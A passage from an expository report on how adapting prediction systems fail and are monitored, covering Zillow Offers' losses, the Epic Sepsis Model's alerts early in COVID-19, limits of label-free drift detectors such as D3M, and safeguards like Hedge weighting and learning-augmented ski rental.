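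It is less clear how sharply the market turned. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that annual growth had since slowed to about 3%. The May figure was probably inflated by comparison with the first months of the pandemic, and both figures track the number of sales rather than prices.

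Zillow's later losses on its remaining houses were smaller than it had expected, and Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling them faster and on better terms than projected. Its forecasts may have been unreliable in both directions, as Barton had said, or the November estimate may have been deliberately cautious.

### Managers who raised the offers

Other accounts put more of the blame on people. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included current and former employees and competitors, said neither bad data nor faulty code had caused the programme to fail. In early 2021 the algorithm had underestimated rising prices, so its offers were weak and Zillow bought fewer homes than it wanted. An unnamed source said Zillow "turned up the dials" in the second quarter.

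Shareholders who sued Zillow allege in their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, that managers had decided the model was underpricing homes. According to a 2024 court order included in Zillow's petition to the US Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026), the shareholders say that purchasing managers then added "overlays" under a plan called Project Ketchup, that these raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

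Bloomberg Businessweek put the total write-down of up to $569 million at about $30,000 a home. Inman reported that Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The largest alleged overlay, 7%, would come to $28,000 on a house at that price. If every offer had included an overlay that large, the overlays alone could account for nearly the whole loss, but the average may have been much lower.

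None of the court rulings Zillow attached establishes these claims. In September 2025 an appeals court decided only that the shareholders could sue as a group. Zillow had argued that it first disclosed the manual overlays in November 2021, which implies that it used them but doesn't show how large they were or what effect they had.

If the overlays did cause much of the loss, a refinement still did harm. Managers added them because they had accurately observed that prices were rising faster than the model predicted, and the overlays were in place when growth slowed. In that case, though, people did the adapting rather than the algorithm, and the algorithm's own lower offers would have been the better baseline.

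### Other reasons Zillow lost money

Darden's teaching case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* suggests adverse selection as one possible cause. Owners often know things about their homes that aren't in an algorithm's data. If the algorithm overvalues half of all houses by 5% and undervalues the rest by 5%, its average error is zero. But if only owners who are offered too much accept, the company overpays by 5% on every house it buys. About 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, so this selection could have been strong.

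Adverse selection can occur even if the world doesn't change. It was presumably present in the profitable quarters too, so it alone can't explain the whole swing. But higher offers or less reliable valuations could have made it worse.

Zillow also struggled to repair and sell so many houses. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time between buying and selling a home rose from about 50 days for sales in March to 84 days in October. Each extra day added interest, taxes and insurance, and gave home prices more time to move away from the forecast. The company's lenders also limited how many homes it could hold for more than six months. In a sample of Zillow's listings, two thirds were priced below what the company had paid, by 4.5% on average. Some of that discount was probably due to the need to sell quickly.

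Comparing Zillow with its competitors could help separate these causes. Redfin, which also bought homes, started making more conservative offers in March 2021, just before Zillow raised its own, so buyers in that market did not have to bid more aggressively. Redfin may have had better forecasts, or it may have been willing to buy fewer homes. A fair comparison would need each company's profit on homes it bought in the same cities and months.

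Zillow Offers is weak evidence that adaptation made an algorithm's forecasts worse. Nothing suggests that its sales data were wrong, and the change in price growth was real. But it is unclear how the forecasting model updated, and the change in the market coincided with higher offers and a backlog of unsold homes.

### The sepsis alert that did not adapt

In the third case, by contrast, the model was frozen. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use software called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who may have it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts, at most one per patient per day, before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19. The table shows some of the weekly figures.

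| Week beginning, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If hospitals had only lost patients who would never have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the ratio of alerts to patients to 14%. The actual ratio was 21%, so the rest of the increase came from new alerts. Most of those appeared between the second and third weeks, when the number of patients had nearly stopped falling.

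At the University of Michigan, nurses complained that the system was raising too many sepsis alerts. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues say the switch-off coincided with the increase in alerts, so the nurses had noticed a real change.

More alerts do not necessarily mean worse alerts, however, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) shows how wide the range of possibilities is. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model flagged 62% of those stays and 12.4% of the others, so about 14% of all stays had an alert, and about one in seven of those involved sepsis.

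Suppose the share of stays with an alert then doubles to 28%. If the number of sepsis cases stays the same and the extra alerts are all false, only about 7% of alerts are correct. If instead the model is as good as before but sepsis has risen to 32% of stays, about 70% of alerts are correct. Both cases produce the same number of alerts, so a hospital can't tell from that number alone whether its model is failing or it has an emergency.

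The truth in 2020 was probably between these extremes. Many COVID-19 patients were very ill, and more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

An adaptive version of the alert could have done better or worse. If it had raised its threshold to keep flagging 9% of patients, nurses would have received about 760 fewer of the 1,363 daily alerts in the third week. But if the patients really were sicker, many of those 760 alerts would have been correct. An algorithm that adjusted only to the volume of alerts could not have distinguished an increase in sick patients from an increase in false alarms.

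Switching the alert off may also have harmed patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that introducing sepsis alerts in emergency departments was associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). That result covers other alert systems as well. Three years earlier, Wong and colleagues wrote that such systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. Neither source establishes whether Michigan's patients were better or worse off without the alert.

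### What case reports cannot show

Well-known failures are a poor guide to how common failure is. Suppose 1,000 organisations deploy adaptive systems and ten of them fail badly. If journalists or researchers write about half of the failures and one in a thousand of the successes, they will publish about six cases, five of them failures, even though 99% of the systems worked. Unreported small failures have the opposite effect, making failure look rarer than it is. A company that loses a little money to a bad update has no reason to announce it, and may not know.

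Case reports also seldom describe what would have happened without the refinement. Flu Trends is the exception among these three because Google archived its estimates and the CDC publishes flu figures, so anyone can compare those estimates with a simple rule's over the same weeks. But measuring the effect of Google's revisions would require the search terms, which Google kept secret.

For Zillow, the most useful record would be the algorithm's price for each house before any overlay raised it, along with the eventual sale price. Comparing the two would show how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the overlays. The comparison would still not account for houses Zillow bought only because it had raised its offer, and those may have been the worst purchases. As with the navigation apps in the 2017 fire, researchers could use the company's own records to answer questions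 that they can't answer from press reports.

Hospitals can more easily check whether an alert has become less accurate, by comparing the model's scores for individual patients, which Wong and colleagues had, with later diagnoses. It is harder to find out whether patients did better without the alerts, because Michigan switched them off while its patients and treatments were changing. A comparison of deaths before and after April 2020 would mostly reflect the effects of the pandemic. A hospital could learn more by switching the alerts off on randomly chosen wards and leaving them on elsewhere, but few hospitals would want to run that experiment during an outbreak.

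## Why the failure raises no alarm, and how well detectors do

Michigan's nurses noticed the change in the sepsis alerts, but organisations usually rely on automatic checks. Common checks look for faulty data or a badly trained model, so they can miss the problem or give misleading results when the data are correct but the world has changed.

### What the usual checks measure

Format and range checks look for missing values, wrong units and impossible numbers. Accurate data normally pass, even when they are unusual, such as a reading of almost no traffic on an empty street. An operator could set limits tight enough to reject the bus line's count of 600, but that count was correct, and on the first day of a permanent rise the check would discard the first evidence of it. The size of a fault also doesn't reliably predict the damage it does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in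 *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short lag in a single column may hurt it badly.

Training loss measures how well a model fits the data it has just learned from. If those data come from a shock, it is a mistake to fit them closely. The recalibrated COVID-19 model likewise predicted far too few winter deaths because it fit a few quiet months well. In test-time adaptation, the loss often doesn't involve the correct answers, so it can fall while accuracy collapses.

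A model's confidence comes from the relation it learned before the change. A router that has learned to send drivers down empty streets would be just as confident in those routes on the morning of a fire. Confidence often drops when inputs look unfamiliar, but the drop doesn't reliably match the loss of accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ImageNet classifier's average confidence with its accuracy on naturally shifted pictures. The average gap was about 18 percentage points, and a standard correction fitted to old data reduced it only to 6.

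Input-drift tests compare new inputs with old ones, so they miss any change that leaves the inputs unchanged. With enough data, they also detect changes too small to matter. For example, if the average of one input moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the shift adds only 0.07 to the test statistic with 100 old and 100 new cases, far below the usual threshold of about 2. With a million of each, it adds about 7.

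Accuracy on held-out past data measures how well a model performs under the old conditions. A frozen model's score on a fixed test set cannot change. An updated model's score measures how much of the old relation it has kept. The check is worth running because a collapsed image classifier would score badly. But so would a model that had correctly learned a new relation, and one that had wrongly kept the old relation would pass.

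### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without new outcomes, a check cannot always determine whether a model is still accurate. Suppose a model that sorts cases into two classes was 90% accurate in the past, and new inputs arrive without outcomes. The model is still 90% accurate if the old rule holds, but only 10% accurate if every outcome has switched to the opposite class. The past records, the model and the new inputs are the same either way, so no check based on them alone can distinguish the two possibilities.

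A label-free detector can use only these things, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. An alarm would be false in the first world and correct in the second, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the reversal 5% of the time, no more often than an alarm that goes off at random at the same rate. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because they are also the same in both worlds.

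A method that estimates accuracy has the same problem. An estimate of 90% is 80 points too high in the second world, and the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 50%, is off by 40 points in both worlds.

A partial reversal is just as hard to see as a complete one. For example, the outcomes might switch only for the streets next to a fire. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses two rules that agree on all the old data and give opposite answers elsewhere. In that case, the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't have to change, because the old data never showed which rule was right for the new inputs.

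A few outcomes would usually be enough to reveal a large change. If the model is either 90% or 10% accurate, checking three random cases and going with the majority tells you which 97% of the time. Smaller changes take far more cases to detect.

### The assumptions that get around the limit

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a method has the full distribution of the old data, including the outcomes, and of the new inputs. It can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if its assumptions leave only one possible relation P(Y|X) there. That relation would also determine the best possible predictor, so measuring accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor.

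Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) has not changed, so re-weighting the old cases gives the new accuracy if the old data cover all the new kinds of input. Assuming label shift also makes it possible to work out the new accuracy. But the same inputs can fit both assumptions, and Garg and colleagues show that the two then imply different error rates.

At the clinic from earlier, 5% of patients had flu. Fever occurred in 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others, so 13.5% of all patients had a fever. Now 31% do. An epidemic may have raised flu's share to 30%, which would be label shift. Or a nearby clinic may have closed and sent over its feverish patients, who have flu as often as feverish patients did before. That would be covariate shift. The clinic's frozen rule never predicts flu, but an adaptive rule that assumes label shift would start predicting it for everyone with a fever.

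| | Epidemic (label shift) | Clinic closure (covariate shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 31% | 31% |
| Feverish patients who have flu | 77% | 30% |
| Errors with the frozen rule | 30% | 10% |
| Errors with the adaptive rule | 13% | 23% |

Adapting cuts errors by more than half in an epidemic but more than doubles them after the other clinic closes. The temperature readings alone can't show which has happened, though a phone call to that clinic could.

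Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study the related problem of learning a good predictor for new data without seeing its outcomes. They show that covariate shift cannot guarantee success unless the old and new inputs are also similar and some candidate rule is accurate on both sets of data. They also describe pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where re-weighting the old data greatly improves the result on one task and badly worsens it on the other.

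*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a measure of similarity called the *discrepancy distance*. Any two candidate rules disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The discrepancy distance is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules. If a relation reverses while the inputs stay the same, the distance is zero. A bound on the model's new error therefore also has to include how often the best old and new rules disagree, which is 100% in this case. Like λ in the earlier bound for corrected models, this term is unknown without new outcomes.

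### Alarms about harmless changes

Detectors also raise false alarms, as CALD did for harmless shifts in tables. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes the same problem in work on moderating toxic comments. Leest and colleagues report that engineers use drift measures in place of missing outcomes, even though these measures correlate only weakly with performance loss.

Suppose ten of every 100 shifts are harmful, and a drift detector responds to 90% of all shifts, harmful or not. It raises 90 alarms, 81 of them for harmless shifts, so the chance that a shift is harmful is still 10% after an alarm. Staff would on average investigate nine harmless shifts for each harmful one, and might understandably begin to ignore the alarms. A detector that responded to 90% of harmful shifts but only 10% of harmless ones would raise 18 alarms, half of them for harmful shifts.

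False alarms waste time, and they can also do harm if each one automatically triggers an update. Even when the shift is harmless, the update can make the model worse, as Tent's updates did on mildly distorted pictures.

### How long it takes to see a fall in accuracy

True outcomes avoid the two-worlds problem, but they take time to arrive. Leest and colleagues mention fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a disputed payment.

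Even after outcomes start to arrive, the operator needs enough of them to tell a real fall from bad luck. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

A 5% test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and 80% power means it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. The table assumes 20 cases a day and a label delay of 30 days.

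| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases needed | Days to collect them | Days from change to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,470 | 74 | 104 |
| 85% | about 250 | 13 | 43 |
| 80% | about 70 | 4 | 34 |
| 70% | about 20 | 1 | 31 |

A fall to 85% therefore takes about six weeks to detect. In that time the system handles about 860 cases and makes about 43 more errors than it would have at its earlier accuracy. A system with 2,000 cases a day could collect 250 in three hours but would still wait 30 days for the outcomes.

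An operator who repeats the test on each new batch of 250 cases should expect one false alarm in every 20 batches, or about every 250 days. Testing after every case would produce false alarms much sooner, unless the operator uses a method designed for continuous checking.

A shock shorter than six weeks would be over before the alarm, and updating the model on it then would only do harm, as in the bus example with late counts.

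*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer true labels. It fills in the missing labels with predictions, then uses a small labelled sample to correct the resulting bias. Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 8% across 10,000 cases. In a labelled sample of 100, they give 7%, but the true rate is 12%. Adding the 5-point difference to the 8% gives an estimate of 13%. The method reduces the cost of labelling, but if a loan takes a year to default, the operator still has to wait for the sample's true labels.

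### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues found a better way to use confidence than averaging it. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a confidence cut-off on old labelled data so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model got 10% of the old cases wrong, the least confident 10% fall below the cut-off. If 15% of the new cases then fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

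This method was wrong by 0.8 points on the ImageNet comparison where average confidence, after correction, was wrong by 6. Its errors on the other standard image and text collections were mostly below 6 points. But when familiar categories contained new subtypes, such as a kind of animal missing from the training pictures, the average error was between 7 and 18 points. An operator would most want a reliable estimate in that situation. The researchers also proved that the method must fail on some shifts.

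### Disagreement between versions of a model

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, a detector that looks for cases where the old data don't settle the prediction. They train the last layer of a network to represent a range of plausible settings instead of one. For each new batch, D3M draws many versions of the model from this range and counts how often each one disagrees with the main prediction. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is in the top 10% of rates from familiar batches. About 10% of batches without any shift therefore trigger a false alarm.

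The table compares D3M with two other detectors on shifts known to lower accuracy. Detectron also uses disagreement, but during monitoring it needs the training data and retrains models. The classifier test checks for input drift by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer version of CIFAR-10 whose creators chose the pictures in a subtly different way. The figures are the percentages of shifted batches that triggered an alarm.

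| Data and detector | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38 | 25 | 69 |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24 | 57 | 82 |
| Heart disease, classifier test | 15 | 51 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10.1, D3M | 40 | 45 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 37 | 54 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10.1, classifier test | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tissue slides, D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 |
| Tissue slides, Detectron | 97 | 100 | 96 |
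| Tissue slides, classifier test | 11 | 59 | 59 |

The drift test was nearly perfect on 50 heart patients and useless on CIFAR-10.1, where the harmful change was subtle. D3M did reasonably well on all three, but its results on heart disease were erratic. With 50 cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

At 20 cases a day, 50 inputs take two and a half days to collect, compared with about six weeks for the labelled test. But testing inputs raises more false alarms, about 15 a year if the operator tests every batch of 50.

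Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested on groups with more and more patients of other ages, performance fell clearly, and all the detectors in the comparison responded.

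D3M's theory assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If accuracy falls under that assumption, the true rule, which fits the old data, must disagree with the model more often than before. If the relation reverses but the inputs stay the same, disagreement also stays the same, and D3M raises an alarm only at its 10% false-alarm rate.

Even when the relation hasn't changed, D3M can miss a fall in accuracy because it uses only the highest disagreement rate. Suppose one plausible rule disagrees with the model on 10% of the old inputs and 8% of the new ones, while the true rule disagrees on 2% and then 6%. The model's error rate has tripled, but the highest disagreement rate has dropped from 10% to 8%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no amount of data helps in such cases. Such cases are less likely when the original model is more accurate, because fewer rules then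 count as plausible.

The theory is weaker on harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues show that a rise in disagreement implies lower accuracy if the rise is at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the distance between old and new inputs and ε is the model's old error rate. But their proof shows that a shift of size κ cannot change any disagreement rate by more than κ, so a real shift can never meet the condition. Their separate limit on false alarms covers only shifts on which no plausible rule disagrees with the model more than before. That is much stricter than requiring accuracy to stay the same, so the evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts comes mainly from the hospital records.

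### Monitoring a model that keeps adapting

D3M monitors a fixed model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor one that updates itself without labels. They flag every case on which the model's uncertainty is above a threshold. The error rate is then

(share flagged) − (share flagged but correct) + (share unflagged but wrong)

Without labels, only the first term, the share of cases flagged, can be measured. Schirmer and colleagues replace the second, the share flagged but correct, with its value on 1,000 old labelled cases and leave out the third, the share unflagged but wrong. If the model flags 40% of new cases, and 5% of the old cases were flagged but correct, the estimated error rate is at least 35%. This is a true lower bound as long as the share flagged but correct has risen by no more than the current share unflagged but wrong.

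The monitor raises an alarm when this bound, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original model's error rate on old data by more than 5 percentage points. The allowance limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 20%, however long the monitor runs. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 5% false-alarm rate on each batch.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about flagged cases, which nobody can check without labels. In the experiments, the assumption held almost everywhere for the adapting models. But the guarantee protects only against false alarms. If a reversed relation makes the model wrong on cases where it is confident, the assumption holds easily and the bound stays far too low to trigger an alarm.

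Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent and three other adaptation methods. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet pictures or on satellite images where errors rose by less than the tolerance. Under severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected a collapse when they ran Tent with a learning rate so high that the model ended up giving every picture the same label.

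The monitor sets a new uncertainty threshold after each update, using the adapted model's results on the same 1,000 old cases. This is probably why it can detect collapse, since a collapsed model gets most of those old cases wrong too. The method needed a different measure of uncertainty for models that adapt only their last layer, because the usual one missed even severe shifts.

The 25-step delay applies to a stream that was noisy from the start. Schirmer and colleagues track the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then 30%. Even with no allowance for chance, an alarm set at 15% would take another 333 steps to trigger, so a shock that lasted 300 steps would not trigger it.

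*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarises another sequential method, by Prinster and colleagues (2025), which adjusts to mild covariate shifts and raises alarms only for harmful shifts, which it then classifies as concept drift or extreme covariate shift. The 2026 paper's criticism is that such detectors lack a procedure for deciding what to do after an alarm.

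### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The right response depends on whether the world has changed or only the recorded data has. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may actually be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some users with their activity and filled in zeros, although their habits and risk of cancelling have not changed. The data is accurate only in the first case, but the two cases can look alike.

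They simulated both causes and compared two existing ways to estimate the model's performance without new outcomes. Importance weighting reweights old cases to resemble the new ones, as if the population had changed. Optimal transport matches old cases with new ones and keeps the old outcomes, as if only the recording had changed. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

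| What really changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording (failed match) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but otherwise did worse than a baseline that assumes performance has not changed. Both methods also did worse than this baseline when the two changes happened together.

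Leest and colleagues get around this by using information from outside the inputs, such as data pipeline logs, which can show that a match failed or a table is out of date. Their method recreates the observed fault and the population change on old labelled data to estimate how the model performs and how much a repair would help. In their experiments, separating the fault from the population change generally improved both estimates.

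When the data is clean, the method mainly helps by ruling out a pipeline fault before anyone retrains the model. Its answers still come from old outcomes, so they would be wrong if people who listen less had become more loyal, perhaps because of a new discount.

### Skewed predictions

Several methods for preventing collapse check whether predictions are concentrating on a few classes. On the hardest long image stream, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and their measure of concentration, with accuracy lower when predictions were more concentrated. That correlation is strong for a signal that needs no labels, but it comes from one adaptation method on one benchmark.

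But such predictions can be correct when the class frequencies really have changed, as they do for a car's camera on a motorway. Resetting the model would then discard useful learning.

Testing the model on a balanced set of old labelled pictures can help show whether it has collapsed or the new pictures really are mostly of cars. If it also calls the old pedestrians cars, it has probably collapsed. If it labels them correctly, the new pictures more likely come from a motorway, although the model could still be failing only on the new kind of picture.

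### Decline and decline below a baseline

Most of these detectors only track decline. D3M compares a model's disagreement rate with its normal level, and Average Thresholded Confidence estimates one model's accuracy. Leest and colleagues compare the model's performance before and after a repair, but don't compare it with a simpler model's. Schirmer and colleagues compare the adapting model's error on new data with the original model's error on old data.

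That comparison measures the total fall in accuracy, not the part due to adapting. If accuracy falls by 10 points, the monitor should eventually raise an alarm, even if a frozen copy would have lost 20. This happened on Schirmer and colleagues' noisy stream, where Tent crossed the alarm threshold later than the frozen model. If accuracy rises, the monitor raises no alarm, even if a frozen copy would have done better.

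Lim and colleagues measure how often the adapting model and a frozen copy give different labels, and use that rate to control how strongly the method preserves what the model learned earlier. The rate also puts an upper limit on the harm adaptation can do. If the two models differ on 4% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

But the disagreement rate cannot show which model is better. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 cases in 100, and under the old relation the frozen copy is right on 15 of them and the adapting model on 5, which makes the frozen copy 10 points more accurate. If the relation reverses, the adapting model becomes 10 points more accurate, even though the inputs and both models' predictions are the same. To find out which model is more accurate, the operator has to run both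 and obtain the true outcomes for some of the cases where they disagree.

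## Rules that keep a refinement from falling far below the baseline

An operator who runs a frozen copy beside the adapting model and learns the outcomes can compare the two and decide how much to rely on each. Several rules do this automatically, and some have a proven limit on the loss. Periodic resetting, slower filters and leaving out shock data can also reduce the damage from a bad update, but they don't compare the refinement with a baseline while it runs.

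### Weighting forecasters by their record

The Hedge algorithm gives each of N forecasters a weight, usually equal at the start. After each round it multiplies every weight by

exp(−η × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The loss is between 0 and 1, and η sets how fast the weights respond. The operator then uses the weighted average of the forecasts, or picks one forecaster at random with the weights as probabilities.

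Suppose a frozen model and its updated copy start with equal weights and η is 0.5. If the frozen model's loss is 0.2 in the first round and the copy's is 0.6, their weights become about 55% and 45%.

Over T rounds, Hedge's total expected loss exceeds that of the best single forecaster by at most

√(T ln N / 2)

The proof tracks the sum of the weights before any rescaling, which starts at 1. After a round where the weighted average loss is m, the sum is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8) times its previous value. The sum is also always at least the best forecaster's weight, which ends at exp(−ηL)/N, where L is that forecaster's total loss. Together, these limits show that Hedge's loss is at most L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and setting η to √(8(ln N)/T) gives the bound.

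With two forecasters and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's total loss exceeds the better forecaster's by at most about 59, which averages 0.6% of the largest possible loss per round. Hedge therefore adds little loss whether the refinement is right or wrong.

An operator who worries more about one mistake than the other can start with unequal weights. If the baseline starts with 99% of the weight and η stays the same, the excess over the baseline is at most 30, but the excess over the refinement can reach 225.

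The limit applies to the total over all rounds, so Hedge can still do badly for a long time after a change. Suppose the refinement loses 0.1 less than the baseline in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0.1 more in each of the next 5,000. By the halfway point, the refinement's weight is about 130,000 times the baseline's, and the two become equal again only at the end. Hedge gains about 470 on the baseline in the first half and loses all of it in the second, although the guarantee holds throughout.

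One remedy is to move a little weight between forecasters after every round, so that a forecaster with very low weight can regain it quickly. This wastes some weight on the worse forecaster when nothing changes.

### Late and partial outcomes

Hedge needs every forecaster's loss from one round before the next begins. If each outcome instead arrives only in time for the forecast 100 rounds later, the operator can rotate through 100 copies of Hedge, so that each copy handles every hundredth round and has its outcomes in time. But each copy then has only 100 rounds to learn from, and its excess loss can reach 5.9. The limit across all the copies is about 589, ten times as high as before.

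Partial feedback leaves some forecasters unscored. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can't score a model that would have accepted them. A standard remedy is to pick one forecaster at random each round and divide its observed loss by the probability of picking it. This makes the estimates correct on average but noisy. If the baseline has a 1% chance of being picked, a single loss of 1 counts as 100. The limit rises to √(2TN ln N), or about 167 in the example with two forecasters.

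### When the best available forecaster is bad

The guarantee is weaker over short periods. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) considers a medical algorithm whose developer proposes an update at each of 50 points in time. A Hedge-type method chooses among ten policies for approving updates. One policy never uses the algorithm and leaves every case to staff, which counts as a fixed loss per case. If that loss is 0.15, the best classical guarantee is only that the average loss will be at most 0.30, twice the loss from never using the algorithm.

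Feng also objects that such guarantees are only relative, because an algorithm can stay close to the best forecaster and still do badly if every forecaster has become unreliable. Including the option to leave cases to staff solves this, because the loss from that option does not depend on how well any model predicts. Feng proves a limit on the average loss in terms of the loss from that option, assuming that conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step.

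In simulations, no single approval policy was best under all conditions. Repeated statistical tests worked well when conditions were stable but badly when the simulated world shifted after each approval. MarkovHedge, a relative of Hedge that allows for switches between updates, showed the opposite pattern. A version of Feng's method that chose among 12 policies did at least as well as the best of four fixed policies in every simulation.

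On real hospital records, Feng's cautious method did only slightly worse than approving every update immediately. Feng replayed ten years of intensive care data, with a developer retraining a model of patient deaths every quarter. The average loss was about 0.08 with Feng's method and 0.075 with immediate approval, while the frozen model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. This was a mild test, however, because the hospital had shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy, which would have blurred any sudden change. The method also needs correctly labelled cases at every step.

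### Spending only what the baseline has earned

Hedge may do badly early and make up the loss later. *Conservative exploration* instead requires the running total of reward to stay above a set share of what the baseline would have collected. It tries the refinement only when the total would stay above that limit even after the worst possible result.

Suppose a shop earns $50 a day at its usual price and wants to average at least $45 while it tests a new one. A day at the new price could bring in nothing, so the shop needs $45 in reserve before each test. Each day at the usual price adds $5, so the shop can run its first test after nine days. If the new price earns $70 a day, the reserve grows from then on and the shop can keep using it. Waiting those nine days cost the shop $20 a day, or $180. If the new price earns only $30, each test uses up $15, and the shop has to return to the usual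 price for three days before the next one. Its average settles at $45, the minimum it set.

This rule requires only the day's earnings and what the usual price would have earned. But the shop has to assume the second figure on every test day. If demand has collapsed and the usual price would now bring in $20, the shop's records no longer measure the loss against the baseline.

### Limited trust in a prediction

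Sometimes a refinement is a prediction that feeds into a conventional rule. The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. A skier who knew the length would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least 100 days and rent otherwise.

The conventional rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. It costs at most $199, when buying on the first day would have cost $100, so it never costs more than twice the optimum. No fixed rule without a prediction can guarantee a lower ratio.

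Now suppose a model predicts the length of the season. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, show that following the prediction blindly is ideal when it is right, but there is no limit on the cost when it is wrong. A skier who expects ten days and rents throughout pays $1,000 if the season lasts 1,000 days, and more if it lasts longer.

Their alternative uses a number k between 0 and 1, set lower the more the skier trusts the prediction. The skier buys on day 100k if the model predicts at least 100 days, and on day 100/k if it predicts fewer. The cost is at most (1 + k) times the optimum when the prediction is right, and at most (1 + 1/k) times however wrong it is. Setting k to 1 gives the conventional rule.

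| k | Buy on day, if the model predicts a long season | Buy on day, if it predicts a short one | Highest cost if right (optimum = 1) | Highest cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With k = 0.5 and a correct prediction of a long season, the skier pays $149, compared with $100 under blind trust and $199 under the conventional rule. If the season ends on day 50, just after the purchase, the skier still pays $149, when renting throughout would have cost $50.

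*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows why a fixed rule can't avoid this trade-off. To stay within 1 + *k* times the optimum when a long season is correctly predicted, the skier has to buy by about day 100*k*. If the season then ends that same day, the skier has paid about 100 + 100*k* dollars when renting throughout would have cost 100*k*, which is 1 + 1/*k* times the optimum.

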